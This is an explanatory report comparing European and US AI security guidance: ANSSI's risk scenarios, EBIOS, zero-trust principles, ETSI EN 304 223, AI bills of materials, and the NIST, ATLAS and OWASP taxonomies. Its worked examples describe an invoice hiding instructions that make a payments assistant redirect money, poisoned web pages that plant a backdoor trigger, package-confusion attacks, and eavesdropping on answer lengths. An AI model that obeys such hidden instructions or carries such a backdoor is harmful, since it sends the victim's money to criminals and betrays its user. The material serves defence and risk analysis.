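Campus Cyber makes two additions that help with weaknesses in ANSSI's text. For R4, it recommends checking outside data for instructions meant to hijack the model, the check the manufacturer needed for its contract. For R25, it recommends looking at series of queries and at queries that come too often. This makes ANSSI's limit on answer length more useful, because even with a limit of 2,000 characters, an attacker could collect 100,000 characters in 50 queries.

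For six recommendations, including those on logging and risk analysis, the group considered ANSSI's text complete and mostly repeated it. Others proved expensive or hard to verify:

| Recommendation | Difficulty | What the group suggests |
|---|---|---|
| R4: assess outside data | The origin of data can be very hard to establish, especially if AI generated them | Use recognised criteria for origin, format and quality |
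| R12: separate the phases | All contributors had trouble obtaining GPUs and separating storage physically | Separate storage logically, rent GPU time in the cloud, use differential privacy |
| R17: deal with side channels | The measures are complex and costly | Concentrate on detection and response, and disguise the length of answers |

The difficulty with R12 is the most serious because separate environments are central to ANSSI's design. The working group reports that the cost of GPUs makes separate servers for each phase impossible within a corporate group. It gives no prices, and its members may not be representative of companies in general. Still, if companies of this size can't afford the hardware, smaller ones probably can't either.

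Of the suggested substitutes, logical separation is stronger than differential privacy. ANSSI accepts logical separation for networks and, as a minimum, for storage, so a company that uses it still follows much of R12. Differential privacy helps hide individual records in the training data, but it does not stop an attacker who has broken into the training servers from moving on to production.

ANSSI's recommendation R17 asks organisations to make sure that their system is not vulnerable to side channels. This is hard to verify because no test can cover every possible side channel, so the practical aim is to make such attacks harder. For example, chatbots often send an answer in small pieces, and the size of each encrypted message can reveal the length of the piece inside. An eavesdropper may be able to guess words from those lengths. To counter this, the system can pad each message by a random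 amount or send several pieces together.

Campus Cyber also offers an alternative for companies that cannot fully apply R9: approval by a high-level committee. Such a committee could approve a type of automation in advance, such as refunds below €50, but it could hardly examine each refund. This limitation will matter more for AI agents, which carry out many steps by themselves. Apart from a few remarks, the group's guide excludes agents, so a company that uses them must decide for itself which steps are critical enough to need a person.

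## How does ANSSI's risk-based approach work?

In its architecture guide, ANSSI tells organisations to analyse their risks before they train a model, but leaves the analysis to them. ANSSI's *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025) covers that analysis in a short document, with five scenarios of how an AI system could be harmed and advice on preventing them.

### Who wrote it and who signed it

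ANSSI presented the document on 7 February 2025, during the Paris AI summit. According to the French version, ANSSI's *Développer la confiance dans l’IA à travers une approche par les risques* (2025), five French public bodies worked on it with the agency: CNIL, the research institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE, the defence ministry's AI agency AMIAD, and PEReN, a centre of expertise on digital regulation.

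Nineteen agencies from 18 other countries, including the BSI, co-signed the English version. Twelve of those countries are in the EU, and the others are Canada, India, Norway, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. No US agency signed, although CISA co-led the 2023 guidelines that the document builds on.

ANSSI's *Sommet pour l’action sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2025), a press release, says the agency first consulted several public and private organisations with experience of AI. It doesn't name them or describe their contributions, so outsiders can't tell how far the scenarios reflect real incidents. Twenty agencies agreed to sign the text, which may be why so much of it is general.

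### EBIOS Risk Manager

ANSSI already had a general method for analysing digital risks, called EBIOS Risk Manager. The AI document never mentions it, but in the French version ANSSI promises to help organisations assess risks and identify measures to control them, in almost the same words it uses for the method in *EBIOS Risk Manager* (2024). An organisation could use EBIOS to turn the five scenarios into a full analysis.

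The method handles common risks, including accidents and natural events, through a *security baseline*, which is a set of rules and standards the organisation should already follow. It reserves scenarios for deliberate attacks. The work takes place in five workshops:

1. *Scope and baseline:* the team lists the information and processes that matter most (usually five to ten) and the systems they depend on. It then identifies "feared events", rates their severity and looks for gaps in the baseline.
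2. *Risk origins:* it decides who might attack and why, and usually keeps three to six combinations of attacker and goal.
3. *Strategic scenarios:* it works out which suppliers, partners or customers an attacker could go through to reach the goal.
4. *Operational scenarios:* it describes the technical steps of each attack and estimates how likely the attack is to succeed.
5. *Treatment:* it combines severity and likelihood into a risk level, chooses measures and records the risk that remains.

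ANSSI's English guide, *EBIOS Risk Manager* (2019), follows a fictional vaccine manufacturer through these workshops. The company rates severity from G1, a minor problem, to G4, which threatens its survival. It rates likelihood from V1, where the attacker has little chance of success, to V4, where the attacker will certainly succeed. ANSSI recommends sorting the resulting risks into three classes. A low risk needs no action, and a moderate one is tolerable if the organisation monitors it and makes improvements over time. A high risk is unacceptable, so the organisation must reduce it soon or give up some or all of the activity.

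The split between baseline and scenarios does not suit AI well. If a model outputs a made-up invoice number, there is no attacker, so the problem belongs in the baseline. But a baseline consists of established rules, and few exist yet for AI. ANSSI's AI document departs from the split by making human and organisational failures one of its five scenarios.

### The five scenarios

ANSSI now sorts AI-specific attacks into poisoning, extraction and evasion. These replace the three classes in its 2024 guide. Evasion covers any alteration of the input data, so it can include an instruction hidden in a supplier's contract, a case the 2024 definitions did not cover.

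ANSSI organises the scenarios by how harm comes about. It lists its recommended measures separately, and the table matches them to the scenarios by subject.

| Scenario | Path | Consequence | Relevant measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised hosting or management infrastructure | An attacker exploits a common weakness, such as a poorly protected administrator account | Loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability at any stage of the lifecycle | Multi-factor login for administrators, access control for critical components, cloud-specific measures |
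| Supply chain attack | An attacker exploits a weakness at a supplier of software libraries, pre-trained models or services | One compromised library could endanger the whole system | Map suppliers, components and datasets; check model files before loading them; assess libraries and plug-ins |
| Spread through connections | An attacker plants instructions in an outside source that a language model reads | Stolen information or commands run remotely, with physical effects if the model is connected to industrial systems | Record every connection and keep only the necessary ones, filter malicious instructions, limit automation of critical actions |
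| Human and organisational failures | Staff trust the system too much, or use public AI tools without approval ("shadow AI") | Unnoticed errors, leaked data, breaches of regulations and, eventually, dependence on AI that people can no longer replace | Train staff and executives, set rules for generative AI, plan how to work without it |
| Malfunction in the system's responses | An attacker corrupts a database used for training | Wrong answers in production, which are especially dangerous in health or physical security | Assess outside data, secure the training data, keep measuring accuracy |

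ANSSI calls the first scenario plausible and critical. In its press release, the agency judged that ordinary cyberattacks were still the most credible threat to AI systems and that AI-specific attacks would remain less credible in the near future. For example, it noted that an attacker would have to prepare long in advance to poison the system behind a warehouse's cameras.

That judgement is less convincing for indirect prompt injection, which an attacker may be able to carry out with just an email. The BSI had reproduced such attacks in 2023, but ANSSI made a single judgement about all AI-specific attacks.

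In the AI supply chain, ANSSI distinguishes computing capacity, models with their software libraries, and data. On 11 February, ANSSI and Campus Cyber ran a crisis exercise with nearly 250 AI and cybersecurity specialists, which tested how people would respond to a supply chain compromise in two scenarios (ANSSI, 2025). According to an ANSSI annex, it was hard to pinpoint the word, phrase or input that triggered a vulnerability. ANSSI also stresses the need to settle which responsibilities belong to the supplier and which to the customer. The exercise helps identify what a risk analysis should clarify in advance, but it can't show how often these attacks happen.

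The fourth scenario has appeared under two names, "long-term loss of control over information systems" and "human and organisational failures". The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on building trust in artificial intelligence through a cyber risk-based approach* uses the first, and Digital Watch's *France’s ANSSI and international partners advocate risk-based approach for secure AI systems* has similar wording. ANSSI updated the publication on 13 February, so both summaries may describe an earlier version. In the version that uses the second name, people lose control gradually, as they stop noticing errors and then forget how to do the work themselves.

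The fifth scenario covers only deliberate tampering with training data, which is narrower than its name suggests. The scenarios also leave out some familiar attacks that ANSSI's definitions of evasion and extraction include, such as an altered X-ray that fools a medical model or a customer who copies a model by asking it enough questions.

### Thirteen questions and a checklist

An appendix lists 13 questions for organisations to ask themselves. Several are standard, such as who has access to the system at each stage and whether everyone has only the rights they need. Others concern purpose, legal compliance, personal data, the need for a cloud service, and whether a malfunction could endanger the organisation.

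ANSSI's questions about suppliers are more unusual. It asks about their reputation and financial health, since a supplier could go bankrupt. It also asks whether the contract lets the organisation take its data back, and whether the organisation could retrieve it in the time available. Over a 100-megabit-per-second connection, for example, retrieving 20 terabytes would take more than 18 days.

The questions have no scores, and ANSSI doesn't specify what should happen if the answer is "no". They are useful for starting a discussion, but two organisations with the same answers could reach opposite decisions.

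The checklist of recommended actions that follows covers personal data and the end of the lifecycle, which ANSSI's architecture guide largely leaves out. It recommends that organisations study the security of every stage up to decommissioning and use secure methods for deleting data, although it doesn't explain how.

### How much the system may do alone

ANSSI advises organisations to set a system's autonomy according to the risk analysis, business needs and how critical the system's actions are. It also advises them to require human approval where necessary and to ensure that the system's complexity, auditability and explainability suit its use. For example, low explainability is acceptable in a tool that suggests meeting times, but probably not in one that decides whom to pay.

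The document contains no scale of autonomy, so each organisation has to define its own levels. The co-signatories also describe the limit on automation differently. The checklist advises organisations to "limit" the use of AI to automate critical actions on other systems, while the Canadian agency's summary uses the word "prohibiting". A company's assistant that sends payments could be allowed under the first wording but not under the second.

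### An invented payments assistant

Suppose a wholesaler wants an AI assistant to read suppliers' invoices, draft the payments and send them. (The company, its figures and its ratings are all invented, but the steps follow EBIOS.)

In the first workshop, the team lists paying suppliers as an important process. The feared event is a large payment to a criminal. The company can send up to €400,000 a day, and losing that much would cause serious difficulties without bankrupting it, so the team rates the severity G3. The team also finds a gap in the baseline, because the assistant's account can both create payments and release them.

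In the second workshop, the team identifies a criminal who wants money. In the third, it finds that he could attack through a supplier with a badly protected mailbox. In the fourth, it describes how he would take over the mailbox and send a normal-looking invoice with hidden instructions for any AI system to use a new bank account. The assistant would then change the account and send the money. Because one convincing email may be enough, the team rates the likelihood V3, or "very likely".

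The wholesaler has decided that a G3 risk is high at V3, moderate at V2 and low at V1, and that a G2 risk is moderate at V3. In the fifth workshop, it compares four levels of autonomy:

| What the assistant may do | Severity | Likelihood | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft and send any payment | G3 | V3 | High |
| Handle only payments up to €500, and send at most €2,000 a day | G2 | V3 | Moderate |
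| Draft payments, which an employee checks and releases | G3 | V2 | Moderate |
| Draft payments, while an employee also phones the supplier about any new bank details | G3 | V1 | Low |

The cap limits the harm from an attack but doesn't make one less likely. If nobody noticed the fraud for a month of 22 working days, the company would lose at most €44,000. Human approval makes an attack less likely to succeed, although a fraudulent payment that gets through could still be large. The employee has to compare the bank details with a separate record, because the draft will look normal. She should also phone a number the company already had, since the one on the invoice may belong to the criminal.

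Approval also helps if the assistant misreads €1,500.00 as €150,000. EBIOS would not treat this error as a scenario because nobody intended it, even though the wholesaler would still lose the money.

The other scenarios show where to enforce these limits. If an attacker takes over the server, an instruction telling the assistant only to draft payments offers no protection, so the bank should refuse any payment the assistant tries to release. Staff also need to remember how to pay suppliers without the assistant. In the press release, ANSSI warns that it is especially hard to find out why an AI component behaved unexpectedly, so an organisation must be able to manage without the component for a long time.

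EBIOS also requires someone to be accountable for accepting the remaining risk. ANSSI wants the team to revisit the analysis after major changes, so the wholesaler should repeat it if, for example, the assistant becomes able to edit supplier records.

### Advice for policymakers

ANSSI and its partners ask governments to do five things:

- support research on attacks against AI, defences, privacy and new offensive uses of AI
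- build the capacity to evaluate and certify AI security using shared standards
- promote good practice, make use of existing rules and share experience
- bring cybersecurity agencies and AI safety institutes together, while defining who is responsible for what
- continue the international work after the summit

The fourth is probably the most useful. If an assistant sends money to the wrong account, it may be unclear at first whether somebody attacked it or the model made a mistake, and two agencies could each expect the other to investigate. But the list has no deadlines or budgets, so it would be hard to show later that a government had ignored it.

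### Scenarios or a list of vulnerabilities?

A list of vulnerabilities would include the same entry, "follows instructions hidden in documents", for both the payments assistant and a tool that summarises newsletters. The scenario shows that the company could lose €400,000 through the payments assistant, whereas with the newsletter tool somebody might read a misleading summary. A finance director can choose among the four levels of autonomy without knowing how a language model works.

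Scenarios also help teams set priorities. Under EBIOS, teams should concentrate on the steps most likely to succeed and on points the attacker may have to pass through. For the wholesaler, the release of the payment is such a point, whether the attacker used a hidden instruction, a stolen password or a compromised library.

However, a team can only analyse attacks it has thought of. EBIOS partly addresses this by having the team check at the end whether any serious feared event has no scenario. A detailed list of vulnerabilities is still useful for finding attacks the team has missed, and ANSSI refers readers to other publications for such lists.

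A bigger weakness is the lack of data on likelihood. ANSSI calls some attacks more credible than others but gives no incident counts. EBIOS lets experts estimate likelihood by judgement. On the vaccine company's scale, V2 means an attacker "could" succeed and V3 means one "will probably" succeed. If a more pessimistic colleague rated the approved payments V3 instead of V2, the risk would be high and the wholesaler would have to change its plan.

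A risk can remain high even after treatment. In ANSSI's own example, one risk stays high because the vaccine company's IT provider resists the security measures. Management considers buying a stake in the provider or replacing it.

The AI document also sets no testable threshold. The wholesaler could set its own. For instance, it could send the assistant 200 invoices with different hidden instructions and withdraw the assistant's right to send payments if it follows any of them. Even if the assistant followed none, a criminal might succeed with an instruction the testers hadn't tried, so the company could reasonably rely on the test for payments of €500 but not for €400,000.

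## What do joint and other national publications add?

ANSSI and the BSI published a joint paper in August 2025 on designing systems that use language models. It applies the same principle that made the wholesaler's payments assistant safest, which is to set limits that hold even after an attacker has manipulated the assistant. Other joint publications cover programming assistants and the components of AI systems. A British code of practice has also become a European standard.

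### Zero trust for a language model

Zero trust starts by assuming that an attacker has already broken in. NKCS's *BSI Zero Trust position paper published*, a notice about the BSI's general view of zero trust, adds that everything in the network should have only minimal rights. Many company networks check people when they log in and then trust whatever happens inside. Under zero trust, each system keeps checking who is making a request and whether they are allowed to make it.

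A language model suits this treatment because a hidden instruction can turn it against its user while its login stays perfectly valid. ANSSI and the BSI discuss indirect prompt injection for this reason, and warn against blindly trusting the outputs or automatic actions of a system that may be compromised, according to Privacy Daily's *French, German Watchdogs Issue Zero-Trust Guidance for LLM Design* (2025). (The article names CNIL as the French author, but it was ANSSI. The paper's date also causes confusion. ANSSI's *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026), the web page for the paper, carries a date in May 2026, while ANSSI gives 11 August 2025 in its list of publications. The later date probably belongs to the page.)

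The paper has six principles, according to Universidad de los Andes' policy database entry, *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust*. The invented examples below illustrate them using the wholesaler's assistant.

*Authentication and authorisation.* An attacker who controls the assistant can use every right it has. The wholesaler therefore gives the assistant its own account, which can read supplier records but not edit them. Each system checks that account at every request.

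Input and output restrictions can keep a hidden instruction from reaching the model or limit what it can do if it does. The wholesaler could remove invisible text from invoices. It could also accept only a supplier number and an amount from the assistant, and take the bank details from its own records. An instruction to pay into a new account would then fail, because the assistant could not submit an account number.

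*Sandboxing* means running a program in a closed environment so that any damage stays inside. If the assistant opens each invoice in a fresh session without internet access, a malicious invoice can't affect the next one or send the company's price list to a stranger.

*Monitoring, reporting and controlling.* Some attacks will get past the other limits. The wholesaler could raise an alarm when three invoices appear in a month for a supplier who normally sends one, and make sure somebody can stop the assistant at once.

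Attackers change their methods, so the wholesaler follows threat intelligence. When researchers describe a new way to hide text in a PDF, the wholesaler adds that method to its tests. This helps only with attacks that somebody has already reported.

*Awareness.* The employee who releases payments has to know that a normal-looking draft can come from a manipulated invoice.

As with the BSI's countermeasures, the most valuable principles are probably those that limit what the assistant can do. ANSSI also highlights transparent decision-making and human supervision of critical decisions. For transparency, a log of the documents the assistant read and the functions it used is better evidence than its own explanation, which an attacker may have influenced.

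The two agencies say that zero trust only partly protects these applications and that "residual risks may remain" even with full adherence, Privacy Daily reports. The wholesaler's case shows one reason. The criminal sends his invoice from the supplier's real mailbox, and the assistant has permission to read it, so every identity check succeeds. Those checks don't examine the meaning of the text, which is where the attack lies. Even with the restricted form, the hidden text could make the assistant draft a €9,000 payment for a €900 invoice, though the money would go to a real supplier, who might return it.

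The paper also deals with the application rather than the model inside it. It lists poisoning among the attacks it addresses, but a company that rents a model with a backdoor can use these principles only to contain the damage. Because the paper prescribes no specific technology, two companies with very different levels of protection could both claim to follow it.

### Programming assistants

ANSSI's architecture guide has only three recommendations on generated code. In October 2024, ANSSI and BSI published *AI Coding Assistants*, a paper on the subject for managers and developers. It concentrates on professional software development and leaves out the no-code tools that worried Polemi and Praça. ANSSI (2024) draws particular attention to services that many customers share over the internet.

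As with other online AI services, the developer's input can leak. A coding assistant may need access to much of a program to complete it, and that code may contain a password left in by mistake. The contract determines what the provider may do with this material.

ANSSI and BSI found that the quality of code from AI assistants varied widely with the programming language and the task, and that mild and severe security flaws were common. This finding describes the assistants of 2024. Models have improved a great deal since, so it is not a measurement of current ones. The advice to check the code doesn't depend on an exact error rate, because one severe flaw in a login page can be enough to let an attacker in.

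The paper also describes three ways to attack a developer through the assistant. One is *package confusion*, which exploits library names that the assistant invents. Suppose an assistant tells a developer to install a library called "taxnumber-check", which doesn't exist. An attacker who notices that assistants often invent this name publishes malware under it, and the next developer who follows the advice installs the malware. Checking that the library exists doesn't help, because the attacker has published one under that name. A list of approved libraries works better.

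The other two attacks are familiar. An attacker can hide instructions in a file the assistant reads, such as a downloaded library's documentation, or poison the training data by publishing insecure code where model developers are likely to collect it.

The agencies recommend a risk analysis, investment in quality assurance teams, and checking and reproducing generated code, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted German-French Recommendations for the use of AI programming assistants*. "Reproducing" presumably means that developers should understand the code well enough to have written it. If an assistant doubles the amount of code but the quality assurance team does not grow, reviewers must either leave half the code unread or spend half as long on each line, so a manager who counts only the extra code will overestimate the benefit.

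Later publications broadened the subject and made the advice more practical. *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* (Ji, Jun and colleagues, 2024) also covers what happens when insecure generated code ends up in the training data of future models. OpenSSF (2025), an open-source security group, offers instructions that developers can paste into an assistant, such as one to check the format and length of all user input. It warns against pasting in instructions that don't apply, because the assistant may then write unnecessary or wrong code to stop attacks that can't happen. OpenSSF bases its advice on expert opinion and the literature, and asks for experiments and feedback, so the instructions are a sensible but unproven default.

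### From the 2023 guidelines to a European standard

The *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which the British NCSC and the American CISA led in November 2023, are the common ancestor of much of this work. They have four parts: secure design, secure development, secure deployment, and secure operation and maintenance. Their European signatories include the BSI and ANSSI. (European agencies often contribute by signing each other's work. Italy's ACN and two Dutch services, the AIVD and NCSC-NL, also put their names to ANSSI's 2025 risk analysis.)

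The British government then consulted on a voluntary code of practice for AI security, which became the basis of an ETSI specification, according to slides by Cadzow. ETSI published the specification in April 2025 and turned it into a full European standard, EN 304 223, that December. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces the standard to both the 2023 guidelines and the British code. The standard's definition of "end-users" still refers to "the voluntary Code", and it defines "affected entities", despite the term, as people and technologies that AI systems do *not* directly affect.

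ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) has 13 principles in five phases. The fifth phase, *secure end of life*, fills a gap in the lifecycles of ENISA, the BSI and ANSSI. An organisation that retires a system has to delete the relevant data and configuration details securely, and involve the people responsible for the data. The railway station would then know who deals with its old footage. But the phase contains only two provisions and doesn't explain how to delete what a model has learned from data when the model stays in use.

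The 13 principles contain 72 provisions, and the wording of each one matters. In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain at least one "shall" and 23 contain only "should". The line between them sometimes falls in surprising places:

| Subject | Required ("shall") | Recommended ("should") |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test the system before deployment | Use independent testers |
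| Logs | Record what users and the system do | Analyse the logs for signs of an attack |
| Recovery | Adapt recovery plans to attacks on AI | Make sure a known good state can be restored |
| Public training data | Document where the data came from and how the developer obtained them | Record at least the address of each page and the time of collection |
| Human oversight | Build and maintain technical measures for it, if it serves to control a risk | Make human oversight possible in general |

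A company could therefore meet the standard by collecting logs that nobody reads. The recommendation on public training data should also be a requirement. If someone planted a falsehood on a website for two hours, then to check whether the false version is in the training data, a developer would need a record of the address and time of collection, not just "public websites, spring 2026".

Some ETSI requirements are stricter than the agencies' advice. Developers must have dedicated environments for development and model tuning, and may keep non-public training data only in the development and training environments. ANSSI's architecture guide recommends something similar, which large French companies found expensive. ETSI's version is probably easier to meet, since it requires technical controls to keep the environments apart, with no mention of separate servers. Companies must also repeat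 the evaluations of any released model they plan to use, instead of relying on the supplier's results.

The standard is weaker on indirect prompt injection. ETSI lists it in the introduction as one of the risks that set AI apart from other software, but none of the 72 provisions mentions it. The instructions on threat modelling give poisoning and two privacy attacks as examples. The most useful provision for an email assistant is a general one that limits the system's permissions to those it needs to work. Another provision requires companies to ensure that their systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks". Nobody can literally promise that for a language model, given the BSI's view that no single defence is "bullet proof". ETSI acknowledges that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls. An assessor would have to decide how much resistance is enough, and ETSI has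 a separate specification on assessing conformity for such questions.

### An ingredient list for AI

ENISA assigned no control to the image classifier that its imaginary medical practice downloads from a technology company. A *software bill of materials*, a machine-readable list of a product's components, would help by letting a customer check quickly whether a newly discovered flaw affects the product. The G7's cybersecurity agencies have extended the idea to AI. BSI's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) set out the concept, and the agencies agreed on what the list should contain in May 2026, after work led by Italy's ACN and the BSI.

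The main threat is an attack through the supply chain, such as a poisoned dataset or a model that somebody has replaced with a manipulated copy. The list of minimum contents from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has 50 elements in seven groups:

| Group | Elements | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who wrote the record, when and with which tool, and a digital signature |
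| System | 9 | The models, databases and other software in the system, and how data move between them |
| Models | 13 | Each model's producer, version, training, known weaknesses and predecessor |
| Datasets | 10 | Each dataset's origin, content, sensitivity and licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software needed to run the system, and a link to any hardware inventory |
| Security | 4 | Controls, certificates, the producer's security policy and links to known vulnerabilities |
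| Performance | 2 | Security measurements, such as robustness, and operating figures, such as uptime |

Suppose researchers discover a backdoor in the classifier that the practice downloaded. If the practice has renamed its version "OsteoScan 2", searching its programs for the original name would find nothing. But the record lists the earlier model each model was made from, so the practice can see that its version may have inherited the backdoor. If the warning concerns a dataset instead, the practice can search the dataset entries.

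Models and datasets also get a *hash*, a short string calculated from the contents of a file. Changing even one of the model's parameters produces a different hash. The practice can calculate the hash of the file it downloaded and compare it with the one the technology company published. If they differ, the file is damaged, somebody has tampered with it, or it is another version. A match shows that the practice has the file the company meant to supply but, as with digital signatures, doesn't rule out a backdoor inserted before the company calculated the hash.

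The record can also have gaps. The group tells authors who can't access the model file to enter its hash as "unknown". This will often be necessary when a company rents a model over the internet. The list also has no element for system prompts (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model), although a small change to them can alter how a chatbot behaves. ETSI recommends logging every change to system prompts.

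The group considered including a system's level of autonomy but decided against it, partly because countries may deal with autonomy in other rules. It acknowledged that the information could help in judging how much damage a compromise might do. The omission is unfortunate because two assistants could contain identical components even if only one of them can send money, and the wholesaler's whole risk analysis depended on that difference.

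According to the group, a bill of materials makes the supply chain more secure only if tools check the listed components against databases of known vulnerabilities.

The new elements add to the general ones for software, so an AI supplier has two lists to work through. The general list changed in July, when CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) appeared with ANSSI, the BSI and ACN among its co-authors. The 2026 list replaces an American one from 2021 and also covers AI software, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials*.

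### Who has to comply?

The zero trust principles, the paper on programming assistants, the 2023 guidelines and the G7 list are all advice, and the G7 list states that it creates no requirements. The law firm Morgan Lewis' briefing *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) contrasts the list with parallel duties under the AI Act, which will be binding once they take effect. The firm thinks a bill of materials could help companies meet some of those duties.

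The requirements in EN 304 223 apply only to organisations that choose to follow it or have agreed to. The deadline of 30 September 2026 for adopting it and withdrawing conflicting national standards applied to national standards bodies, not to companies that build or use AI. The Estonian edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no EU directive or regulation behind the standard. A company that meets the standard may have useful evidence for a regulator, but it has not necessarily complied with the AI Act.

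As with AIC4, a customer can make any of this binding by contract. The medical practice could require its supplier to meet EN 304 223 and deliver a bill of materials with every new version. The contract should also require somebody to analyse the logs and specify which entries in the bill of materials may be marked "unknown".

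## How do European threat categories compare with US-origin ones?

A European company may keep a risk register that follows ENISA's or the BSI's categories but hire testers who report their findings under American names, so somebody has to work out which entries match. The main US-origin frameworks come from NIST; MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government; and OWASP, a foundation that works on software security.

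### The three US-origin frameworks

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the current edition of NIST AI 100-2, classify attacks that exploit the way AI systems learn from data. They separate *predictive* AI, such as an image classifier, from *generative* AI, then group the attacks by what the attacker wants to damage: availability, integrity or privacy. Supply chain attacks have their own group, and generative AI has one more, *misuse*, in which the attacker gets around restrictions that the system's owner has set. The classification also covers the stage at which an attack happens, what the attacker can control and how much the attacker knows. Each attack has a number, such as NISTAML.023 for backdoor poisoning. The index has 36 entries but only 23 numbers, because the same attack can serve several goals. (Confusingly, "model poisoning" has three numbers.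 NIST has also flagged an error on the first page of Vassilev and colleagues' index, so anyone copying from it should look for a correction.)

MITRE ATLAS describes an attack from beginning to end. According to *Analysis of attacks on AI systems* (2026), a white paper by a Hub France IA working group, it has three levels: *tactics* (what the attacker wants to achieve), *techniques* (ways of achieving it) and *sub-techniques* (more precise variations). The white paper lists 14 tactics, from reconnaissance (gathering information about the system) to impact, such as a denial of service. Most of them, including stealing passwords, are also used in ordinary computer break-ins. The two specific to machine learning are gaining access to the model and preparing the attack on it. MITRE keeps revising ATLAS online, so the list may have changed.

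The OWASP Top 10 for large language model (LLM) applications ranks the vulnerabilities its contributors consider most critical. In the edition that Hub France IA uses, these are prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, supply chain weaknesses, data and model poisoning, improper output handling, excessive agency, system prompt leaks, embedding weaknesses, misinformation and unbounded consumption of computing power. The entries are selected only for their importance, so they differ in kind. Prompt injection is an attack, excessive agency is a weakness that lets a system take harmful actions, and misinformation is a bad result that can occur without an attacker. OWASP also has a separate top ten for general machine learning.

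### The frameworks side by side

The ANSSI column covers the agency's 2025 risk analysis, and the BSI column covers the current edition of *Generative AI Models*.

| | ENISA 2020 | ENISA 2021 | BSI | ANSSI | NIST AI 100-2 | MITRE ATLAS | OWASP Top 10 for LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Threat | Threat, with its vulnerabilities | Risk | Scenario | Attack | Technique | Vulnerability |
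| Grouping principle | Cause and intent | What happens to the model | Who causes the harm, and how | How the harm comes about | Type of system, then attacker's goal | Attacker's aim at each step | None |
| Accidents and failures | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | A few |
| Attacker's goals and knowledge | Motives of each type of attacker; knowledge in a few entries | Knowledge, for evasion | Goals, through the groups | Left to the organisation's own analysis | Both | Goals, as tactics | No separate headings |
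| Lifecycle | 12 phases | 10 stages | Planning to operation | Advice for every stage | Training and deployment | Steps of the attack instead | None |
| Link to controls | None | 37 controls, through vulnerabilities | 20 countermeasures, in a cross-reference table | Separate checklist | Mitigations for each class of attack | Mitigations for techniques | Advice for each entry |
| Ranking | None | None | None | General remarks only | None | None | 1 to 10 |
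| Updates | Followed by the 2021 list | Partly reused in 2023 | Revised twice | Small update within days | Two final editions | Continuous | Occasional editions |

The biggest difference in content concerns accidents. The BSI has an entry that covers a town's chatbot inventing a deadline, for example, but NIST AI 100-2 does not. In AI 100-2, Vassilev and colleagues deliberately exclude flaws that cause failures without an attacker, as well as ordinary cyberattacks on the computers that run a model. Vassilev (2024), in *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, separates adversarial risks from "inherent" ones, such as bias and invented facts, and refers readers to other standards for the inherent risks. A town that used only AI 100-2 would therefore miss the chatbot's mistakes, but it might catch them if it used NIST's publications as a set.

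The European lists, however, contain little about the capabilities an attacker needs. Vassilev and colleagues name six for attacks on predictive systems and four for attacks on generative ones. For example, an attacker with *query access* can send questions to a model, and one with *model control* can change its parameters. They also classify attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system. The attacker knows everything in a *white-box* attack, little or nothing in a *black-box* attack, and something in between in a *grey-box* attack.

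This helps a company decide which attacks to take seriously. A bank whose loan model is available only to its own staff can give lower priority to attacks that rely on query access, at least until it puts the model on its website. In 2020, ENISA described the motives of criminals, spies and insiders, but not what each would have to control to carry out a given threat.

Only OWASP ranks its entries. The ranking is convenient for a small team with no time for its own analysis, but it is the same for a tool that summarises newsletters as for one that sends payments. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend how much risk is acceptable because that depends on the use, and ENISA gave much the same reason for not ranking its threats.

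Most US-origin frameworks have had more updates than their European counterparts, though NIST has updated its AI 100-2 taxonomy more slowly than it intended. Vassilev has described the taxonomy as maintained annually. Digital Policy Alert's *Published updated NIST Guidance on Adversarial Machine Learning Threats (NIST.AI.100-2 E2025)* dates its two final editions to January 2024 and March 2025, and NIST's page for it lists no successor. The BSI published three editions between May 2023 and January 2025, a faster pace than NIST's during that period.

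### The same word for different attacks

Matching entries by name is risky because the frameworks use some of the same terms for different things.

The European and US-origin definitions differ most on *misuse*. The BSI uses the term when a model works as intended but its user has harmful aims, such as a criminal asking an unrestricted model for a phishing email. Vassilev and colleagues reserve it for attacks that get around a technical restriction, so they would count the same request only if the criminal had to bypass a restriction to get an answer. The BSI would classify that bypass as evasion.

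*Evasion* has at least three meanings. NIST uses it for altered inputs that fool predictive systems, and treats attacks through prompts separately. The BSI counts prompt injection as evasion. In ATLAS, "defense evasion" means getting past security measures, which doesn't have to involve fooling a model.

An attacker normally needs only to query a model to carry out *membership inference*. Hub France IA's summary of OWASP's general machine learning list instead describes an attacker who manipulates the training data so that the model exposes sensitive information. A team that followed this definition would check who can edit the data and might overlook attacks that use only queries.

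ENISA and NIST also define *model poisoning* differently. ENISA's 2020 list uses the term for replacing a legitimate model file with a poisoned one. NIST's definition is broader and includes an attacker sending harmful updates while several organisations train a model together.

European and US sources mostly use the name "prompt injection" but classify the attack differently. The BSI treats it as evasion, NIST gives it a class of its own, and Hub France IA calls it "a poisoning of the prompt data". A company that switches from one scheme to another could therefore see its count of poisoning incidents change even if the attacks stay the same.

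### Case one: poisoned training data

Suppose an attacker publishes hundreds of web pages that recommend a fraudulent supplier whenever they mention a rare product code. A developer collects the pages and trains a language model on them. Months later, a buyer asks the model about that code, which acts as a backdoor trigger, and the model recommends the supplier.

In both cases below, an asterisk marks a placement inferred from a framework's definitions. The others follow its own wording.

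- *ENISA 2020:* "Backdoor/insert attacks on training datasets", in the category of nefarious activity. "Data poisoning" also fits.
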